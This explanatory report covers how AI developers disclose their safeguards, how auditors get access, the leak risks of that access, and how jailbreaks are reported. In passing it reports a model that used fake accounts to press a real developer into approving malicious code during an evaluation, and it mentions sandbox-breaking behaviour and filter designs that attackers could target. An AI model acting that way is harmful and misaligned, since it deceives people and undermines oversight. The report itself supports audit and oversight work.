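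Developers can also add another layer of safeguards or redesign the existing ones, as Anthropic did after one universal jailbreak. Repairs to a guardrail on the operator's own servers reach every user at once, whereas software patches often don't. Anderson describes Eric Rescorla's argument that publishing and fixing software flaws may do more harm than good, because patched software is hardly any harder to attack while unpatched software becomes trivial to attack. A hosted guardrail has no unpatched copies, so the argument applies more strongly to open guardrails, where thousands of businesses may keep running an old version.

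Evidence from software also suggests that the form of disclosure matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the potential targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. These results concern particular flaws, so they are weak evidence about the effect of naming a guardrail, which does not by itself provide a working attack. But if full disclosure speeds up attacks even where vendors can issue patches, it is probably riskier still for a flaw that retraining can't reliably remove.

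Even so, publishing a flaw that nobody can fix may help people who rely on the safeguard. Hall and colleagues describe how organisations once released "anonymised" data, including records from AOL and Netflix, believing that nobody could identify the individuals. Researchers then showed that they could. No anonymisation method has since proved perfect, and the released data stayed public, but organisations now seem less willing to publish such data. Similarly, a business that learns a guardrail has a lasting weakness can stop using it to protect anything important.

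An operator can measure how far the objection applies to a particular guardrail. After each retraining, the operator can resend the requests that once got through, along with new variants of them. If nearly all of these now fail, the guardrail behaves much like ordinary software and the case for openness is stronger. If most variants still succeed, the operator has reason to keep the details private for now and to stop treating the guardrail as its main protection.

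## How auditors get access and what that access risks

An operator can keep the details of its guardrails private and still show them to an auditor. Researchers disagree about how much an auditor needs to see, and anything the auditor sees could leak.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A chatbot accepts so many possible inputs that auditors can try only a tiny fraction, and the results depend on which ones they think of. Finding no failures proves little without further assumptions. Auditors also can't test a filter on its own. A developer that knows the test questions in advance could change the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

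Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get. It doesn't require the developer to reveal trade secrets, and the same test works whatever is inside the system, so auditors can easily repeat it after the system changes. They also value it because any bad output definitely comes from the system under test, whereas a suspicious item in the training data, for example, may never affect what users see. In a product with several layers of safeguards, though, a bad output shows that the product failed but not which safeguard let it through.

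These positions overlap, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits miss some things, such as whether a developer follows good practice. But they think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process, because anyone who audits many systems can't tailor the procedure to each one. They suggest deciding how much more access to give by treating the audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and asks what evidence would overturn it.

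Suppose the furniture shop claims its bot grants at most 2% of fraudulent refund requests, and an auditor sends 100 of them (all numbers invented). If the auditor presumes the claim is true, 6 granted refunds would be strong evidence against it, since a bot that grants 2% would grant 6 or more only about 1.5% of the time. If the shop has to prove its claim, even refusing all 100 requests isn't enough, because a bot that grants 2% would do that about 13% of the time. The bot would have to refuse 149 requests in a row for the shop to reach 95% confidence.

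The auditor can run either test with black-box access, but would need records to check a claim about how staff handle flagged accounts. The access an auditor needs therefore depends on the claim, and checking claims about individual safeguards usually requires more access than checking claims about the whole product.

### What deeper access adds

An auditor with white-box access to a guardrail can use its internal calculations to search automatically for requests it misjudges. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as slower, indirect versions of such searches. The auditor can also alter the model's internal state, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger with text. If a safeguard withstands these methods, the auditor has better evidence that it will withstand attackers who can't use them.

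White-box searches have the clearest advantage on image classifiers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that, for language models, some black-box methods are competitive and people who write attacks by hand are among the most effective testers. They recommend combining the approaches because each finds different failures.

White-box access to the main model also lets an auditor retrain it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's trained refusals. Testing for this matters most for products whose customers can retrain the model.

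An auditor with outside-the-box access can check a guardrail fix more thoroughly. If the developer supplies the old and new versions of the guardrail and the examples used to retrain it, the auditor can test whether the new version improves only on those examples or also on similar requests that were not in the retraining data.

A developer can give auditors different levels of access to different parts of a system. For example, it could share the weights of a small input guardrail while keeping the main model on its own servers. A leak of the guardrail would be serious because attackers could practice evading it, but a leak of the main model would be worse because they could run it without any guardrails or account checks.

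### Sharing details without publishing them

Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to give auditors deep access while keeping the models on the developer's servers. Developers can combine several of them.

Through a restricted interface, the auditor sends a program to the developer's server, which runs it on the real model or guardrail and returns only the results. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model before submitting them to run on the real one. It can be hard to decide which results are safe to return. Casper and colleagues say that a small subset of a model's weights probably reveals little, but certain combinations of weights and internal activity could let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest a process for settling objections to particular requests. Without one, a developer could refuse any inconvenient test on security grounds.

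Auditors can work in secure rooms at the developer's premises, on computers from which nobody can copy files. This allows more flexible testing than access through an interface does, but it costs more. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

Under confidentiality agreements, auditors promise not to disclose what they learn and accept penalties if they do. Financial auditors already work under such agreements, are trained to handle sensitive information, and follow rules against conflicts of interest.

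Under **staged access**, the auditor receives details in steps, as the work requires them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a simple form in which assessors get models intended for public use by default, and helpful-only models or non-public information when an evaluation needs them. Staging also suits an audit that begins with a blind test and continues with an informed one.

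Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within the company for an extended period. They can watch the safeguard configuration change from week to week, whereas a visiting auditor might see only the version the company prepared for the visit.

| Arrangement | What could still leak, and through whom |
|---|---|
| Restricted interface | An auditor, or a thief with the auditor's login, could collect enough results to imitate a guardrail. The developer's staff could read the auditor's tests. |
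| Secure room | An auditor could remember a threshold or a gap in coverage and repeat it outside. |
| Confidentiality agreement | An auditor could break the agreement, and a hacker could steal the auditor's notes. |
| Staged access | An auditor could leak whatever the stages so far have revealed. |
| Embedded evaluators | An evaluator could reveal unreleased products and unrepaired flaws, or take that knowledge to a rival. |

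Secure rooms protect a model's weights much better than they protect a safeguard configuration. An auditor can't memorise billions of numbers, but can easily remember the most damaging fact about the furniture shop's filter, which is that it doesn't check photographs. To protect facts like this, the developer has to rely on the auditor's discretion and limit how many people know them.

Developers already accept the risk of leaks from their own staff. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They think the right measures could reduce the risk of leaks from audits to that of common existing practices.

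A developer that sees an auditor's test requests can train its safeguards on them, which can spoil the audit. OpenAI says it has offered assessors "zero-data retention where needed", which means it doesn't keep their inputs and outputs. An auditor who plans to reuse tests next year has good reason to ask for this.

### The RUSI matrix

Hurel and colleagues examined the security risks of evaluator access in a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on three workshops in late 2025 and on consultations that brought the total to 39 experts. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how far each kind of access could contribute to threats such as model theft, jailbreaks and accidental exposure. The table gives the ratings most relevant to safeguards.

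| What the evaluator can do or see | Jailbreak or safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Access that continues after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and read outputs | High | Low | Medium |
| See configuration, such as system prompts | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| See evaluation data and results | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Read the model's internals | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Change the model's internals | High | Medium | High |
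| Use the tools and connections around the model | Medium | Not rated | High |

A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without this kind of access. The riskiest kind of access overall is the ability to change a model's internals, because someone who has it could remove safety features or insert a hidden weakness that affects every later user.

A developer deciding whether to admit an auditor should ask what the auditor would get beyond what customers already have. The high jailbreak rating for ordinary queries can mislead the developer. Jailbreaks require queries, but every customer of a public chatbot can already send them, so one more person with black-box access adds almost nothing to the risk. A list of known weaknesses from internal tests could be far more sensitive, although its jailbreak rating is only medium.

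The matrix also has no separate row for guardrails. Hurel and colleagues group input and output filters with the tools and connections around the model, although a filter's name and its threshold differ greatly in sensitivity. They call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and developers, evaluators and security specialists took part in the workshops.

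Material shared with approved outsiders can leak. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers its LLaMA model without adequately restricting access to it, and the complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta couldn't recall the copies. A leaked guardrail setting would be easier to deal with, since the operator could change it.

Many of the recommended protections are ordinary computer security measures, such as logins that expire automatically, hardware security keys, session logs and a check of the evaluator's own security before access begins. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for the technical measures, and make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for most procedures and all contract terms. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) warns of theft, manipulation and data loss in remote evaluations, and describes a lack of recognised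 standards for conducting them securely.

Hurel and colleagues focus on what people might do with access, whether deliberately or by mistake. A model can also cause harm during a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in an AISI evaluation, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. None of the confidentiality measures above would have protected that developer. Evaluators therefore also have to isolate tests from the outside world, especially when the model's safeguards are off.

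### Who approves the auditor's findings

OpenAI requires outside assessors to sign confidentiality agreements, and it reviews and approves their publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. This review could catch a detail that an assessor didn't realise would reveal an unfixed flaw. It could also stop an assessor from attributing a result to the public product when it came from a model without safeguards.

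However, requiring approval gives the company under assessment a say in whether the public learns the result. In one contract excerpt that OpenAI has published, assessors need OpenAI's written approval before any publication, whether or not the text contains secrets. The excerpt doesn't limit the grounds for refusal or set a deadline for a decision.

This excerpt also treats the outputs of non-public models as confidential. For most models, this restriction should end when OpenAI releases them. But OpenAI doesn't release helpful-only models to the public, so results from them could stay confidential indefinitely unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. An assessor may need those results to show how much harm the safeguards prevent.

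A second excerpt is more permissive. It exempts non-commercial research from confidentiality if the findings come from a generally available version, and it ends most other confidentiality after two years. Trade secrets stay protected for as long as they are secret, and a company could plausibly claim that a guardrail's threshold is a trade secret.

Requiring company approval for publication could distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose assessors complete 20 studies, half of which find a serious weakness, and the company approves every favourable report but only half of the unfavourable ones. The public then sees 15 reports, and only a third of them describe a serious weakness.

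Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it does this, and it has approved reports by several assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. But readers can't tell from these reports whether it refused others. A better contract would let the company remove only specified secrets, within a fixed time, and let the assessor say publicly that the company had removed material. The company could publish its factual objections next to the report instead of making approval depend on them.

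Payment raises a similar concern. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. An assessor who hopes for another contract may still want to stay on good terms with the company. Cen and Alur use "third-party auditor" only for people the audited organisation didn't hire, and call those it did hire "external auditors". By their definitions, the paid assessors OpenAI calls third parties are external auditors.

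AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* presents freedom from conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to examine, as a main benefit of independent evaluation. Government testers don't depend on developers for their income, but they can still depend on them for access.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to test before release. According to *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, by The Next Web, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The Next Web had not verified the story independently. Anthropic had given access to comparable American organisations.

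Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

Because Anthropic restricted the model to approved partners, AISI couldn't open an account and test it as a customer, so it lacked even the black-box access that Cen and Alur consider the minimum. The model also has relaxed safeguards, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, so outside testing of those that remain would have been particularly useful.

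On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with models the companies had launched two days earlier, including Claude Opus 5.5. Mint suggests Anthropic was already following the request when it withheld Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have given this as its reason.

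A senior US official described the request as existing policy for "every new frontier model". The policy sets the order of testing and doesn't permanently exclude AISI. But if the American review ends shortly before a launch, AISI may have too little time to find flaws and retest the repairs. Much of the benefit of the 2025 tests of OpenAI's safeguards came from repeating that cycle.

AISI's December 2026 results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that some access has continued, but not whether AISI had the model before its release.

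Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory, since an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". The Next Web points out that withholding one model may be a single decision rather than a policy. The later White House request makes that less likely, although it shifts part of the responsibility from Anthropic to the US government.

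Mandatory testing in Britain would not fully solve the problem, because a British law could conflict with US export restrictions on AI models. The US imposed such restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

### Whether auditors have a right to see the safeguards

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to get access. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can fine a developer that refuses access.

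The Commission can therefore probably obtain much of a safeguard configuration, especially since it can also demand information needed to assess compliance. But this power doesn't extend to auditors the Commission hasn't appointed. Article 92 also refers to access to the model, so a developer might argue that it doesn't cover a separate guardrail.

Independent evaluators have a weaker claim under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code commit to giving evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define appropriate access. An evaluator who wants a guardrail's settings would therefore have to argue that the settings count as sufficient information.

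A law can require an audit without giving the auditor access to the system's internals. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year, with a public summary. Auditors can check for bias largely by comparing outcomes for different groups. A safeguard audit that worked the same way would test only the product as a whole.

Illinois's SB 315 concerns annual audits, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, which helps customers check who conducted an audit. Neither an annual audit duty nor a registry by itself entitles an auditor to see the safeguard configuration. To give auditors that access, a law or contract has to specify which documents, settings and test versions the developer must provide, and who settles disputes between the developer and the auditor.

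US federal testers rely largely on agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. In August the administration met technology companies to finalise a pre-release security review that would apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It was unclear then whether the White House would publish the details. Independent auditors benefit from federal reviewers' access to safeguards only if the government shares its findings.

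Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept embedded evaluators. Someone who works inside a company could see its safeguard configuration in more detail than any visiting auditor, but a pledge alone would give them no way to regain access if the company later closed off part of the system. The pledge would be worth more if evaluators could inspect the running configuration without requesting each item and could publish without the company's approval. Rotating evaluators would also help, since people who work alongside a team for years may become reluctant to criticise it. The EU's Digital Services Act bars auditors of very large online platforms from auditing the same company for more than ten consecutive years.

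The accord between the White House and AI companies is voluntary, so it doesn't give auditors an enforceable right of access. An auditor working under it would still need a contract with the company specifying which safeguards the auditor will examine and what access they will have to each.

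## What developers publish about their safeguards and what they withhold

Auditors can negotiate for access, but most customers have to rely on what a developer publishes. The main public source is the system card, which describes a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Even a long card may contain little about safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. Going by its table of contents, about eight of them deal with the cyber safeguards, compared with 27 for the assessment of the model's own welfare. Of those eight, one is on the safeguards themselves, three are on what they cover and four are on attempts to break them.

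### The latest system cards

Fable, which anyone can use, is the same model as the restricted Mythos but has stricter safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in the card's summary as having "more permissive safeguards" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but writes in a later section that it "has no safeguards". A reader who knows which version produced a score therefore may not know whether any filter was running.

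Anthropic replaced both versions in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2's classifiers block high-risk cyber tasks, such as writing code that exploits a vulnerability, and most biology research. An older Claude model still answers the blocked requests. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

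These percentages imply slightly more than Anthropic states. If every block was for either cyber or biology, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cyber, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. But the percentages don't show whether the change was an improvement. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 700 harmless requests and 300 harmful ones (invented numbers). Fable 5.2 would block 450 of the same 1,000. The 550 requests it stopped blocking might all be harmless, which would be an improvement, or they might include 150 harmful ones, half of those Fable 5.1 caught. A reader needs the test results behind the claim about robustness to tell which happened.

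Anthropic gave an absolute figure for an earlier version in its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Anthropic also discloses which way it has adjusted some settings without giving their values. It says in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while it works to reduce false positives. This explains to customers why the model may refuse legitimate work while giving attackers almost no useful information.

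NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes a two-stage cyber filter on Claude Opus 5. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. An auditor who knows this would want to test the probe first, because the classifier never receives the conversations that the probe misses.

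OpenAI names the main safeguard layers of GPT-6 Astra and reports a 91.5% refusal rate for the model alone. It also reports that Astra's monitorability, roughly how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025), which is older than the other cards, lists training measures, safety filters and the kinds of content the model should not produce. It gives automated safety test results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers can see whether the model improved but not how often it failed. An improvement of five percentage points, for example, could mean that violations fell from 6% to 1% or from 45% to 40%.

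| Level of detail | Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5 and 5.5) | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 3 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Classifiers, fallback to older models, monitoring across requests | Trained refusals, classifiers, later detection, monitoring for misaligned behaviour | Training measures, safety filters |
| Coverage | Named cyber tasks and most biology research | Cyber abuse, and monitoring of all work in which the model uses tools | Categories of prohibited content |
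| Measured performance | Changes in the number of blocks, and an absolute trigger rate for Fable 5 | 91.5% refusal in cyber jailbreak tests of the model alone | Changes from the previous model |
| Identity and design | A probe followed by a classifier (Opus 5) | Classifiers that read internal activity | General types of measure |
| Operating settings | A wider margin, with no figure in the summary | A stricter boundary for riskier accounts, with no figure | None in the card, though developer documentation lists adjustable blocking levels |

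All three companies are fairly open about which safeguards they have and what those safeguards cover. They differ most in how much they disclose about measured performance, which customers need to judge whether a safeguard works.

### Redactions and silent omissions

Unlike an unmarked omission, a redaction usually lets readers see that something is missing and ask about it. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a broader assessment than a system card, lists one item in its contents only as "[Appendix redacted]".

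In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic said it had redacted text that "would directly increase risks related to misuse" or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Under the second criterion, Anthropic itself judges whether the public benefit justifies revealing its own commercial information.

Anthropic has since changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing severe risks. According to Webull, the company must now disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, though this doesn't help with facts that no one has written down.

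In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice for eleven months that its classifiers against biological weapons were not working on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an internal setting meant only for Anthropic's employees had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 contractors used these platforms, which handled 133 million conversations. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found 1,197 suspicious transcripts but no clear malicious use.

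In the February Risk Report, Anthropic did not treat these platforms as a source of risk because it had not yet discovered the gap. An unredacted copy would therefore have been just as misleading on this point. In a May 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic had described real-time classifiers and said that some users were exempt from them. An auditor could have asked for a list of every exemption and compared it with the traffic that actually bypassed the classifiers.

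Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the August report using internal documents. According to the Russian article's summary, the model judged the report mostly candid but criticised it for leaving out the most informative incident. Anthropic published the review and called the criticism fair. Readers could therefore learn that an important incident was missing, although a company's own model is not an independent reviewer.

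### Published system prompts

A few developers publish their system prompts almost in full. Anthropic, for example, lists updates to its system prompts among the documents it releases for users. These prompts contain safety instructions, so publishing them reveals the exact wording of one part of the developer's safeguards.

The instructions in a system prompt can make a model safer. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse at responding to users who discuss suicide, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Updates to the system prompt of its claude.ai chatbot largely fixed these problems. Businesses that build products on the same models write their own prompts, so they don't get the fix automatically, but they can copy the relevant instructions from the published prompt. Attackers gain little from publication by comparison,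 since system prompts often leak anyway.

xAI began publishing the prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages. Outsiders soon found a recent line in the published prompt that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI later blamed a different piece of code, which had fed older instructions to the version of Grok that answers posts on X. The published prompt gave outsiders a lead within hours, but if xAI's explanation is right, it was not a complete record of the instructions Grok received.

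### Guardrails anyone can download

Developers can also release a guardrail's weights, as Meta did with Llama Guard, Google with ShieldGemma, and OpenAI with gpt-oss-safeguard. Llama Guard sorts text into hazard categories, and ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a text breaks a given policy. OpenAI's model takes a policy written by the operator and reasons about whether the text complies.

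Outside testers can do much more with a guardrail whose weights are published than with one they can reach only through a chatbot. They can send it millions of requests without an account, compare how it performs in different languages, examine its internal scores and retrain it to see whether a repair works. They can also repeat the same test a year later, because no one else can change the copy they saved. Attackers can use the same weights to practice their attacks.

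Testers with the weights can also measure what a different threshold would do. Suppose they score 100 harmful and 100 ordinary requests once and save the scores (all numbers here are invented). At a threshold of 0.50, the guardrail catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 10 of the ordinary ones. At 0.80, it catches 85 and wrongly blocks 2. If a product receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, the lower threshold would catch 10 more harmful requests but wrongly block about 8,000 more ordinary ones. Someone testing only the finished product would see results just for the threshold its operator had chosen.

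Releasing a guardrail doesn't reveal which products use it. If researchers find that Meta's Llama Guard misses a certain kind of fraud, every business that runs it has reason to worry, but the researchers can't tell whether the finding applies to a Meta product unless Meta confirms that the product uses Llama Guard. If a furniture shop announces that it uses Llama Guard, it reveals something about its own defences that Meta's release did not.

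OpenAI went a little further when it released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, saying that it used a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, in its own safety systems. Outsiders could therefore study the general approach, but their results might not apply to the internal version. With this kind of guardrail, the written policy matters as much as the weights. If two shops ran identical copies, one with a policy against refund fraud and the other with a policy against threats, the first would miss threats and the second would miss refund fraud.

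### What the rules require

Three sets of rules cover public reporting by the largest developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to companies that have signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic explains how it meets both SB 53 and the Code in a single document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

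| Rules | What the developer must publish | What it may remove | Who can see the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks | Whatever it must remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The law gives no official routine access, but the developer must keep the removed text for five years |
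| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework, under terms close to California's | Details whose removal protects trade secrets or public safety, among other grounds | The 2025 bill gave state officials almost full access, but later amendments moved the law towards California's model |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | Details that would weaken its safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The European Commission's AI Office |

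Under SB 53, the developer must also describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it removed. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that redacts the failure rate of its biological safeguards could therefore break the law by falsely calling them highly effective.

In explaining its 2025 redactions, Anthropic weighed its trade secrets against the public's interest in them. SB 53, a later law, doesn't require developers to make that comparison, so Anthropic's stated standard was stricter in this respect.

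The European arrangement requires companies to disclose less to the public than California does, but more to the regulator. Signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks, but the AI Office receives the full documents, redacted only where national security law requires it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from models that companies use internally, but no official there routinely compares the published framework with the full text.

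All three sets of rules concern severe risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm that a large developer's filter against fake bank emails prevents would usually fall outside that definition, and the furniture shop is far too small for any of these rules to apply.

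### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the companies and indicators changed between editions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Many of the indicators cover topics such as training data and computing power, so readers can infer little about a company's safeguards from its score.

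*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), covers 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. For 25 of them, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no public information about third-party testing. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

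Both indexes predate the system cards from the second half of 2026. They also measure disclosure rather than the quality of the safeguards, so a company could score well by describing a weak guardrail in detail.

### Is security an excuse?

Critics can point out that a developer with weak safeguards can justify secrecy in the same way as one with strong safeguards, by saying that the details would help attackers. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

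Asking the company directly may not produce full answers. In a letter to Anthropic about security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that it said the company had failed to answer fully. One was about which models and what period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered. The answer would help outsiders judge how complete the review was, and it seems unlikely to help anyone get past a filter.

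Developers can reply that outsiders don't need the settings they withhold. This is a good argument for withholding thresholds, because customers can't judge their protection from a threshold alone. Two guardrails could both use a threshold of 0.80, with one catching 94 of 100 harmful requests and the other catching 40. Attackers who have a copy of the guardrail, however, can use the threshold.

The reply is much weaker for measured performance. A catch rate of 40% is what a customer most needs to know, and the public also has a strong interest in it if the safeguard is meant to prevent severe harm. An attacker may use the figure to choose a target, which can justify delaying publication while the developer makes repairs, but not keeping the figure secret for as long as the product exists.

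The reply also doesn't apply to the thresholds that developers use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without stronger protection, because an attacker can't use them to evade a classifier. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi discusses biological risks and asks what higher test result would have led Anthropic to conclude that the model had crossed its next threshold.

Publishing such thresholds also lets outsiders notice when they change and debate whether the change was sensible. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* compares two published versions of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The earlier version covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and the current one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

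### Checking the redactions

An outside reader who sees the full document can check whether material was really withheld for security reasons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this for several Anthropic reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. In a later review, METR saw five passages withheld from the public and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

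The reader also needs to be able to criticise the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. But the reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal report, so they could judge the report's reasoning but couldn't search the company's records for anything it left out.

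In its June 2026 progress report, METR says the breadth and depth of its access in one project let it set a bound on risk without caveats it had needed in earlier projects.

The updated Responsible Scaling Policy lets Anthropic divide the unredacted material among several reviewers, which limits how much any one of them could leak. Dividing it could also hide gaps between safeguards. If two reviewers each read about only one of the furniture shop's guardrails, neither can tell that a photographed forged receipt would pass both. At least one reviewer should therefore see what every layer covers, even if others check the settings.

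Reviewers could also publish a count of redactions by reason. Suppose a report has 20 redacted passages, and the reviewer finds that 12 would help attackers, 5 would reveal trade secrets and 3 would only embarrass the company. The reviewer can publish those numbers without disclosing the passages, and the company then has to justify the last 3 redactions or restore the text.

If developers set a date for reconsidering each redaction, it would become clear over time which reasons for withholding were good. If the shop withholds the gap in its photograph checks for security reasons, those reasons no longer apply once it closes the gap. A developer that keeps hiding an old failure after reliably fixing it is probably protecting its reputation or a trade secret, and should say which.

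Finally, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the full text on the day it releases the redacted version. If a court or regulator later obtains the original, it can compute the fingerprint again and check whether anyone has changed the text since. The developer would have to add a long, secret random string to the text before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, if the only missing detail were a threshold with two decimals, an attacker could fingerprint the text with each of the 100 or so possible values and find the match.

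## How researchers report ways around safeguards

Reviewers invited by a developer can raise problems with its staff, but an outsider who finds a way around a safeguard first has to work out whom to tell. Ordinary software has a long-established routine for this, called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after the developer has had time to fix the problem.

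### Coordinated disclosure in ordinary software

Suppose a researcher finds that a bank's app sometimes shows one customer another customer's statements. She first reports this privately to the bank. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends receiving such reports through a dedicated email address or secure web form that is easy to find and accepts anonymous reports.

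The bank's staff then triage the report by reproducing the flaw, checking whether they already know about it and deciding how urgent it is. Next they write a fix and get it to customers. Finally the researcher publishes the flaw, so that customers learn they were at risk and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

People who find a flaw often set a deadline for publishing it, because a vendor that could delay publication forever would have little reason to hurry. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can turn to an outside coordinator. One coordinator, CERT/CC, has passed reports between finders and vendors since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

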